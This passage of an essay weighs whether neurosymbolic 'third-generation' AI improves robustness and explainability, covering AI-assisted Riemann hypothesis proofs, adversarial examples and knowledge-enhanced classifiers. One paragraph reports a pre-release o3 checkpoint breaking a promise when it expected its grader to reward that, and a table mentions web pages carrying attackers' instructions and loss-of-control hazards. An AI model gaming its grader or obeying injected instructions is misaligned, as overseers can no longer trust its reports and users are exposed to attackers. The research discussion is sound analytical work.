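The first complaint was about multiple-choice questions on a textbook passage and its diagram, where the Tsinghua system did only slightly better than guessing. The nearest well-known test today is probably MMMU, which has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, each with at least one image, such as a chart, a circuit or a chemical structure. These questions are harder than the school science in the Tsinghua test, and guessing would get roughly a quarter of them right. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56% in late 2023, and the company reported 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 figure is more than a year old.

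*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that, on text alone, language models score above 90% on the most popular exam-style benchmark. It introduces a much harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues had blamed the poor results partly on the meaning words lose when converted to vectors. Today's models still convert words to vectors, but a transformer recalculates each vector from the surrounding words, so "a mountain is a dog" and "a mountain is never a dog" no longer look much the same. They also expected that building a usable store of common sense would be AI's "Manhattan Project". The industry did spend money on that scale, but mostly on computers to learn from existing text and very little on people writing down facts.

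### Games with hidden pieces

The second complaint was that reinforcement learning, which had mastered Go, often did badly with uncertainty, hidden information or scarce data. Hidden information is a real difficulty. In Go, the value of a position depends only on the board, whereas in poker it also depends on what the opponent believes. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If a fraction b of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

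200b − 100(1 − b)

which is zero when b is one third. A program that bluffs more often than that loses to an opponent who always calls, and one that bluffs less often gives up money whenever the opponent folds to its good hands. It has to learn how often to bluff, and then do so unpredictably.

The Tsinghua article's reference list includes a good counterexample. In the video game StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2019 that their program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Even more information is hidden in the board game Stratego, where neither player knows the rank of any of the opponent's 40 pieces at the start. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its online games against expert Stratego players in 2022. In November 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego program that was far stronger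 than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

The complaint about scarce data has held up better. Each of AlphaStar's agents played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft during training, and no hospital could let a program practise on patients that way. Language models partly get round this by learning from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they don't start by acting at random. But that works only where the text covers the subject, and success at Stratego doesn't show that deep learning can handle a rare disease.

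### Sensation and perception

Zhang and colleagues' third and most philosophical complaint was that networks had reached sensation but not perception, because they picked up local patches rather than meaningful parts such as legs and a tail.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One example, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To answer, a model has to separate the words, find the right letter in each and connect it with its colour, which no patch will do. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, so it is no longer right to say that networks only sense.

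They are, however, unreliable. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five models averaged 86%. If they had always failed on the same few questions, the stricter rule would have made no difference. Many of their mistakes must therefore come and go with the wording or the luck of the run. A model with an independent 3% chance of error each time would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time:

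0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

For someone who checks a single answer, 97% may be good enough. An attacker who can keep rephrasing the question is in a better position, because about one easy question in seven has a version or a try on which the model fails, and finding it takes no gradients and no carefully computed noise. (The test does make models look somewhat worse than they would on easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.)

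Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. This fits Zhang's diagnosis fairly well. A model that misreads the third letter as blue can't correct the mistake by thinking carefully about the word "blue". *StateSight* (2026) tested whether models can work out a spatial arrangement from a picture. Its largest class of errors was also seeing or reconstructing the picture wrongly, ahead of faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave models 2,876 short questions, covering tasks from reading text in images to tracking objects, and found consistent weaknesses on things people do easily.

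It is unclear how long this will last. Google says that leading models made significant progress on its exam in the six months before the exam's release. Nobody has shown that fixing the remaining errors requires symbolic methods, and more and better pictures may be enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that deep learning has not stalled comes from mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers were delighted in 2021 when a model scored 55% on grade-school word problems, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve. By July 2025, an OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

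Few people took that as a sign that AI would solve the great open problems next. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote at the time that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles, but said some of the obstacles might be overcome soon.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

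ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other number except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a smooth estimate.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that this brought the hypothesis no closer to being solved. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released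 a proof that he had found with Claude. He said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

By then OpenAI had announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September. Deep learning's limits are still unknown, but it had not reached them in 2020.

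### What the proof checker adds

Both companies wrote their results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and offers m + n as half of the total. The kernel checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) and accepts the proof. It would have rejected m × n. The kernel applies exact rules that people wrote, as older symbolic AI did, and does not choose which number to try.

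A checker matters more as proofs get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.999. A proof of 5,000 steps is then sound with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

If the kernel checks each step and the model tries again after a rejection, the finished proof is sound, and the model needs only about five extra tries in total, provided it can find a valid step at all. Leading public models did not have this check when they attempted *First Proof*, a set of ten unpublished research problems from early 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that, according to the organisers, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, and two of those proofs passed expert review.

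Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to check. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day in a joint statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers, some written independently in other programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

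The communities also had to make sure that the proof was of the right statement. No kernel can check that, because it has no access to what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had written the formal version, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exception for −2, the statement would be false. If it were restricted to numbers with real part above 1, where zeta has no zeros, it would be easy to prove and worthless, yet Lean would still certify the proof. The specification for the water tank full of sewage had the same flaw. The Riemann hypothesis is about as favourable a case for specification as there is, because specialists could vet a few lines that everyone already agreed on.

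Explicit symbols didn't make the proof easy to understand either. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Litt as saying that it was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. A few days later, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau and colleagues released a version of about 76,000 lines. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all of its Lean code while people gave direction and advice, and no mathematician had yet read it through. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, were readable because they cited a handful of rules at a time.

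### Who does what in a geometry proof

Claude and Lean together look a lot like the combination of learning and logic that Zhang wanted, but whether they are depends on what each part contributes. Each part's contribution is easier to see in AlphaGeometry, an earlier system that solves olympiad geometry problems with a neural network and a symbolic deduction engine. Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University described it in *Nature* in January 2024.

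Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. The engine applies its written rules of geometry to the facts it has but can't complete the proof. The network then suggests adding a point D halfway between B and C. Now BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the two smaller triangles share the side AD, so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. If the network suggests a useless point, the system wastes time but never asserts a false theorem.

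The symbolic engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. It solved 18 with hand-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the trained network instead. But the network had learned from 100 million examples that the engine generated, so its skill also depended on the engine's written rules.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, divides the work similarly for other kinds of mathematics. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a search explores them, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Training then rewards the network for each completed proof. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

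A year later, OpenAI's general language model scored 35 points without Lean or any other tool, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. This counts against the view that the symbolic part makes these systems capable. It does much less to weaken the case for a checker as a safeguard, because human judges had to grade the prose, and they could not have graded 17 million lines that way.

### Marcus's claim and the reply

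Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long called for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, thinks the argument has been settled in his favor. He made this claim in a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, and has repeated it in 2026. In his view, the companies that had promised to succeed by scaling up networks were quietly adding symbolic tools, especially code interpreters. When a model writes a Python program to solve a puzzle and then runs it, a classical symbol-manipulating machine does the work.

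The companies' figures partly support him. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and about 39% with them. But the tools included web search as well as Python, so some of the gain probably came from looking things up, and the two scores do not show how much came from each tool.

A defender of deep learning can reply that nobody programmed the knowledge in by hand. A Python interpreter contains no facts about chemistry. The model learned the chemistry from data, learned when a program would help, and wrote the program. Unlike XCON's rules, the rules of Python or Lean's kernel are few and general, and they need hardly any upkeep. On this view, an interpreter is just another way to use computation, as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends.

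Mathlib complicates this reply. It is a huge body of formal knowledge, mostly written by people, and Alpöge's proof builds directly on it. The proof was about seven times the size of the library, which puts Mathlib at some 2.5 million lines. Mathlib looks like a successful version of Cyc, in a subject where a single consistent knowledge base is possible. But the division of labour is changing here too. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a start-up's AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, some 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues complained that extracting knowledge from raw material was slow and mostly done by hand. Neural networks now do much of that work, which neither camp had quite anticipated.

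Marcus seems to have been right about architecture, and his opponents about where the knowledge comes from. He was right that exact, rule-bound computation would remain useful, and many enthusiasts for pure scaling dismissed it too quickly. But in his 2020 programme he also called for a network that handles variables internally, and attaching an interpreter doesn't provide that.

### What Tang Jie expected and what Zhipu built

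The work of Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, provides a test of these expectations. In 2021, Tang led the development of Wu Dao, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest language model. He hoped, in Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, that the next generation of such tools would combine language models with "large-scale knowledge graphs, and logical reasoning". A knowledge graph is a network of explicit facts, such as an arrow marked "capital of" from Beijing to China. This combination is very close to Zhang's third generation, and Tang was well placed to build it because his group had built a large knowledge graph in Chinese and English.

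Tang's company, Zhipu, went another way. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of talks from a summit that January, Tang recalls that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs and "firmly paused" them to put everyone on large models. So the pause came before the forecast. He describes GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025, as bringing together reasoning, coding and the ability to act as an agent, and he doesn't mention a knowledge graph. (Zhang Bo gave the summit's closing remarks.)

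Tang was half right. Reasoning did arrive, but the model learned it instead of relying on a separate logical component. Tang's team did use the knowledge graph to help train Wu Dao. But facts used as training data lose the main advantages of explicit knowledge, because nobody can delete a given fact from the trained model or guarantee that the output will be consistent with it.

### Counting any tool as a third generation

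If any use of a symbolic tool makes a system third-generation, then third-generation systems already exist and should already have the security they were meant to bring. Even a chatbot with a calculator has all four ingredients on Zhang's list. But symbolic tools differ greatly in what they can rule out.

| Tool | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement may be the wrong one |
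| AlphaGeometry's engine | Each deduction follows from the rules of geometry | The network may never suggest a useful point |
| Python interpreter | The program runs as written | The program may answer the wrong question, or do harm |
| Search engine | Nothing about whether a page is true | A page may be false, or contain an attacker's instructions |

The symbolic part can reject a bad idea from the network only in the first two rows, where it prevents the idea from becoming a certified proof. An interpreter will correctly run a program that deletes a company's files. A search engine can even make a system less secure, because it lets anyone who can publish a web page feed text to the model. Most of what people ask of chatbots falls under the last two rows, since no kernel exists to check legal advice or whether an email is a fraud.

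OpenAI's o3, one of the two models in Marcus's title, can search the web and run code, so it is a third-generation system under the loose definition. The late checkpoint of o3 would break a promise when it expected its grader to reward doing so. That checkpoint had received no safety training, so the released model may well behave better, but an interpreter would have run code from either one.

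## Whether added knowledge makes AI more robust and easier to explain

An interpreter attached to a chatbot is a weak test of Zhang Bo's idea, because nobody designed the interpreter to make the chatbot harder to fool. Other researchers have tested the idea more directly by adding written rules to a classifier and then attacking it. Expectations for combining data and knowledge were high. Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022), in *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, wrote that techniques using both should intuitively be more accurate, reliable and robust, and that many recent works had proved this.

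One of their own examples suggests that built-in knowledge doesn't always protect a network. They count the convolutional network as an early success for this approach, because its designers built in the fact that a small visual pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. But the network that labelled the Alps as a dog was convolutional, and so was the one whose supposed bird detector responded to doctored beer bottles. Whether knowledge protects a network must depend on what that knowledge is and on what makes the network easy to fool.

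### Patterns that work until someone changes them

The Tsinghua group argues that a network is easy to fool because it never learned the parts that give an object its meaning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed nearly the opposite, that the network has learned real patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a tail or a faint texture that no person would notice.

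They make this exact for a choice between two classes. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f be any function that turns a picture x into a number. In slightly simplified form:

useful: E[y × f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min y × f(x + δ)] > 0

The minimum covers every change δ that the attacker may make. Suppose a feature for the shape of the ears is always +1 or −1 and has the right sign 80% of the time. Its average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and an attacker who can lower it by only 0.1 leaves it at 0.5. A texture feature has the right sign 95% of the time, so its average is 0.9, but faint noise can lower that average by 2, to −1.1. Ordinary training favours the texture feature, which strongly indicates the wrong animal under attack.

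To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class, added faint noise until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and then replaced the true label with the target. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

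With randomly chosen targets, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When the targets followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for instance, the network still got 43.7%. This is more surprising, because a network that had learned only what people can see in those pictures would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The noise must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

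This result counts against the view that fragility comes from incomplete and noisy data. More and cleaner photographs of cats would contain the same faint patterns, and a network would still gain accuracy by using them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the weakness will remain unless training explicitly discourages the use of such patterns. They also conclude that robust and interpretable models will require people to build human assumptions into the training, which is quite close to what Zhang Bo wants. The two sides disagree about whether the network has failed to learn or has learned too well, but neither expects it to learn which patterns people care about just from being trained for accuracy on ordinary data.

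Some researchers dispute this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should count as features. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would make the two diagnoses harder to separate, since a network could rely on sensible evidence and still be easy to fool.

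Ilyas and colleagues also allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes, and there is now good evidence of one. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of an attacked network from different random starting weights. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, the alteration was probably using a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original, they called it an adversarial bug, which depends on a weakness in that network's particular weights.

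Bugs were easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured some altered pictures. Those from an ordinary attack kept their false label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for pictures designed to fool only one copy, which mostly regained their correct label. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mainly used the fragile patterns.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures and found that ordinary training on the cleaned pictures gave a fairly robust network. Under a stronger attack, such a network got only 2.0% of pictures right, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, which trains the network on the attacker's inputs. The cleaned pictures also still contained fragile patterns. Cleaning the data this way therefore does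 not replace adversarial training.

### The standard a hybrid has to beat

RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks defended image classifiers under the same conditions. On its main CIFAR-10 list, an attacker with full access to the network may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. A program called AutoAttack tries four kinds of attack, and a picture counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly after all of them. A version of the list from about the end of 2020 includes an ordinary network that got 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0.00% under attack. The best of the defended networks got 65.87% right under attack.

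*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, by July 2026, the most robust network classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% of unaltered pictures. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different network first on the same list.) The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the most robust network makes about 590 more mistakes per 10,000 unaltered pictures. An attacker can still defeat it on about one in five of the pictures it would normally classify correctly.

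Bunzel complains that papers on robust networks rarely mention the first of these drawbacks, the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Across all the defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list, this accuracy averages 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of the gap is due to older designs, and it is 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each value only half as much, the ten most robust networks still average 13 points below the best.

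These networks are robust mainly because of adversarial training, rather than written facts about horses or lorries. A hybrid would have to be more robust than they are to show that such facts are needed. RobustBench is poorly suited to testing this because it restricts the designs it accepts. A classifier combined with rules needs an attack tailored to it, and RobustBench's maintainers value such attacks but find them too slow to standardise.

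### Asking a shape detector about a stop sign

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds knowledge to a road-sign classifier. Two kinds of rules connect the main network to simpler detectors for colours, shapes and contents. Permissive rules go from the evidence to the sign (if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign), and preventative rules go from the sign to the evidence (if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon). The system weights each detector by its reliability and chooses the answer that best fits the weighted rules and the main network's prediction.

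A calculation with odds shows how this could defeat an attack. Suppose stickers have fooled the main classifier, which now gives odds of only 1 to 9 that a sign is a stop sign. A shape detector reports an octagon and a text detector reports the word STOP. Each report is six times as likely for a stop sign as for any other sign, and the detectors make their errors independently, so each multiplies the odds by 6:

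1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, and the system gives the right answer. Now suppose the attacker fools both detectors as well. A wrong report from either one divides the odds by 6:

1/9 ÷ 6 ÷ 6 = 1/324

The fooled classifier alone gave the right answer a probability of 10%, and if the attacker also fools both detectors, that falls to 0.3%. The rule that stop signs are octagons is still true, but it now supports the wrong answer. Fooling one detector is enough to remove the gain, because its wrong report cancels the other's right one and the odds return to 1 to 9. With four detectors, the attacker would have to fool two. The gain therefore depends on having enough parts that fail independently.

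Gürel and colleagues prove a theorem with the same assumption. In a simple case there are n detectors for each kind of rule. Each one reports correctly with probability α and falsely with probability ε, whether or not there is an attack. Even if the main network fails on every attacked picture, the system's accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, three detectors of each kind guarantee 78% and ten of each guarantee 99.3%. Mediocre detectors can therefore make an excellent system if their errors are unrelated. But all of them receive the same pixels, so one change can cause errors in several at once, as with the detectors for legs, head and tail.

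The experiments used twelve types of German road sign, with American stop signs substituted for one set of tests. Stickers on stop signs cut the main network's accuracy from 100% to 5%, and adding the detectors and rules raised it to 87.5%. The detectors and rules also raised accuracy from 43% to 72% against faint noise of up to 8/255 on all the signs, and from 34% to 63% against an artificial fog designed to mislead the network. They lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point. Adversarial training alone never did better than 50% against the stickers, and it did worse than ordinary training against the fog.

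But Gürel and colleagues also trained a network without rules on pictures in which an attacker had filled a small rectangle with harmful noise. It got 90% right against the stickers, slightly more than the ordinary network did with the rules. (Every score in the sticker test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used 40 pictures, so the difference may be a single sign.) Adding the rules raised its score to 100%. Against the fog, it did no better than an ordinary network until it had the rules. The best argument for adding knowledge is therefore that it helped against many kinds of attack at once, including kinds that nobody had trained the network to resist.

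The main weakness of these tests is the attack they used. Parts of the system have no gradients, the slopes an attacker follows to find harmful changes, so Gürel and colleagues could not attack the whole system directly. In the tests above, they computed the changes against the main network alone, which corresponds to the first line of the odds calculation, where the detectors are assumed to escape the attack. They also attacked through a substitute network trained to imitate the whole system and report that the advantage persisted, but an imitation is usually a less exact guide than the system itself.

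This objection matters because many defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. A missing gradient often makes a weak defence look strong in its inventors' tests, because it stalls a standard attack. An attacker who knows the design can replace the abrupt step with a smooth approximation and continue the attack.

### Proving how much the rules help

A later project tried to avoid guessing what an attacker would do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, measured how much of a system's accuracy they could certify. (The first author is Jiawei Zhang of the University of Illinois, not Zhang Bo.) Their system, also called CARE, combines a main classifier with many detectors and gives each written rule a weight. To certify an answer, they have the system classify thousands of copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and take the most common answer. If its lead is wide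 enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration smaller than a radius R can change it:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the random noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 1 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 1.28. The probabilities are estimated from samples, but each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate covers the detectors and the reasoning as well as the main classifier, so it still applies if the attacker targets them too.

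The results below give the share of test cases that each system classified correctly with a certificate of the stated size.

| Task | Alteration covered | Best system without rules | CARE, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 50 kinds of animal | Radius 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Reading 50 five-letter words | Radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Recognising 12 types of road sign | Radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
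| Detecting malicious PDF files | Any 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The words were a favourable case because there were only 50 of them and any three letters in their right places could identify one. The rules could therefore make up for letters that the detectors misread. Even with no alteration, the rules raised accuracy from at most 59% to about 97%, so much of the benefit came from making a hard reading task easier.

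For the malicious files, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5%. But they also trained a system on the same extra labels (whether a file has each of 14 telltale features) without the rules, and it reached 53.8%. Nearly all the improvement at that size of alteration therefore came from the labels. The rules helped more against smaller alterations, adding almost five percentage points when the attacker could change five features.

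The road signs offer the most informative comparison, because Gürel and colleagues had reported very large gains on the same twelve types. In CARE, the rules added about one point. The tests are not equivalent, since a certificate covers faint changes rather than stickers, and the models compared with CARE had already been trained to withstand noise. Still, the smaller gain is consistent with the earlier system having benefited from an attacker who mostly ignored its detectors.

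That leaves the animals, where 1,590 rules (raccoons are furry, a big cat is a lion or a tiger) raised the score 26 points above the best alternative. This is strong evidence that knowledge can improve robustness, but the protection is narrow. Each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and the radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 allows all of them to change by about 0.005, or just four of them to change from 0 to 1, so a sticker would be far outside it.

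The labels are also imprecise, because the animal dataset assigns attributes to species rather than to individual photographs. The tail detector is therefore trained to report a tail in every picture of a fox, even when the tail is out of sight, and it may partly learn to recognise foxes. This doesn't invalidate the certificates, but it makes the detectors less independent than their names suggest.

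### Obeying the rules with the wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues studied that problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They call it a reasoning shortcut, in which a hybrid obeys its rules and gives the right answers but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols.

Their example is a driverless car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data label each scene only "stop" or "go", so the network has to learn which symbol belongs to which object. Because both symbols lead to "stop", the network can label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians without making a wrong decision, and nothing in the training would reveal the mix-up.

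Now suppose someone transfers the network to an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency. A pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light, and the ambulance drives on. This failure happens without an attacker, even though the new rule is sensible and the reasoning is valid.

Suppose the network treats every pedestrian alike and every red light alike. It can label each kind of object as a pedestrian, a red light or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. All nine produce the right decisions for the car, but only one labels both kinds of object correctly. More training data of the same kind would not rule out any of the other eight.

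Marconato and colleagues propose several remedies. The most direct is to have people label some of the concepts, for example by marking which scenes contain a pedestrian. Another is to train the network on several tasks whose rules help distinguish the concepts. Adding the ambulance's rule to the car's would cut the nine combinations to two, the correct one and one that also reports each pedestrian as a red light. A third is to require the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which is harder if it has merged two different objects. Engineers can also design the network to process objects separately. Each remedy removes some shortcuts, but none is certain to remove them all.

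Researchers have since tried to expose the shortcuts that remain. In 2024 Marconato and colleagues introduced BEARS, which trains several versions of a system to differ in the concepts they assign as much as the data allow. If some versions output "pedestrian" and others "red light" for the same input, the symbol is ambiguous, and people can see where more labels would help most. The same year Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of test tasks with a tool for checking in advance how many shortcuts a task permits.

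Gürel and colleagues, like the CARE project, largely avoided the car's problem by training each detector on its own labels. This works for twelve road signs, but people have to choose the concepts, label examples of them and write the rules, which brings back some of the work that made expert systems hard to maintain. Gürel and colleagues acknowledge that every new application would need its own experts and probably its own construction.

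### What MYCIN left out

The case for explainability seems easier to make, since a hybrid can at least print its rules. MYCIN could do this in the 1970s, but it couldn't give the justifications for its rules. William Clancey discovered how much the missing justifications mattered when he built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students using those rules.

One of MYCIN's rules was, in effect, not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could output the rule correctly, and a student could memorise it, but neither could work out from the rule alone when to break it. A doctor who knows the reason might still prescribe the drug to save a child's life, accepting that it could stain the teeth.

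Another rule, about meningitis, required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author had put the age requirement first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the printed rule did not distinguish that requirement from medical evidence. Clancey concluded that MYCIN's builders had put several kinds of knowledge into one format, and his next program, NEOMYCIN, kept diagnostic strategy separate from medical facts.

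Hybrids have inherited this limitation. One of CARE's rules is that a malicious PDF contains an "OpenAction", an instruction that runs as soon as somebody opens the file. Such an instruction helps someone spread a virus, but the rule doesn't include that reason or explain why some innocent files have one too. A security analyst can supply the missing argument, but an office worker who wants to know why the system blocked an invoice probably can't.

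In other respects, hybrids serve users better. If a system identifies an animal as a raccoon because it is grey and furry, anyone can check this against the picture without specialist knowledge. Disagreement between the parts is also informative. If the main classifier labels a sign "speed limit" but the shape detector finds an octagon, operators have a reason to distrust the result, even if they can't tell which part is wrong.

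But these explanations have two gaps that MYCIN's did not. When a physician typed HOW about the gram stain, the explanation ended with a person who had looked at it. The same question about fur ends with a neural network, whose weights are as hard to read as any other network's. In CARE, a second network also does the reasoning. Exact calculation with the weighted rules takes exponentially longer as the number of predictions grows, so Jiawei Zhang and colleagues trained a network to approximate it. MYCIN printed the rules it had run, but CARE can only print the rules its reasoning network was meant to follow, and the network may not have followed them exactly.

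Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that as long as a classifier relies on patterns people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. If a fur detector responds partly to a texture too faint for people to see, "furry" does not fully explain its answer, even when the animal is furry. Making detectors robust and explaining them accurately are therefore partly the same problem, as the Tsinghua group also believed, and naming a detector after a concept does not solve it.

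In the stop sign example, once an attacker has fooled both detectors, the system can explain that the sign is almost certainly not a stop sign because it has no octagonal outline and no word STOP. A passenger looking at the sign would reject this at once, but one looking at a screen might find the wrong answer more convincing with the explanation than without it.

Only experiments with people can settle how often that would happen. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for DARPA that Clancey helped to write, argue that researchers should measure how well the person and the machine perform together. They suggest testing whether users can predict a system's answers or detect its faults. CARE's evidence about explanation comes from case studies, which show what the system can display but not whether a user would notice its errors.

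## Whether technical design can take the place of regulation

Few would dispute that technical faults need technical solutions, since no law can stop a network from labelling a picture of the Alps as a dog. The stronger claim for a third generation of AI would be that a good enough design makes regulation unnecessary. Zhang Bo does not make that claim, and Weinberg rejected it even while promoting technological fixes, but a buyer or legislator could easily infer it from the promise of AI that is secure by design. Even if somebody built a hybrid that withstood every known attack and gave explanations users could check, a hospital thinking of buying it would still need a way to confirm both properties, and a rival could still sell a cheaper system that had neither.

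### The four hazards one at a time

The strong claim does much better against some hazards than against others.

| Hazard | What a better design could prevent | What it could not do | Who would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Many wrong answers on unusual inputs | Decide which errors are acceptable, or compensate the people they harm | The buyer, and an inspector where the stakes are high |
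| Attack | Alterations of a kind the engineers allowed for | Cover kinds nobody thought of, or make owners install the defence | Testers who attack the system as hard as a criminal would |
| Misuse | Requests that are harmful whoever makes them | Separate honest requests from identical dishonest ones | Companies that host models, and banks, mail providers and police |
| Loss of control | Some unwanted goals, and actions that a monitor can block | Make a rival adopt the same design | Evaluators with access during training, and someone who can halt it |

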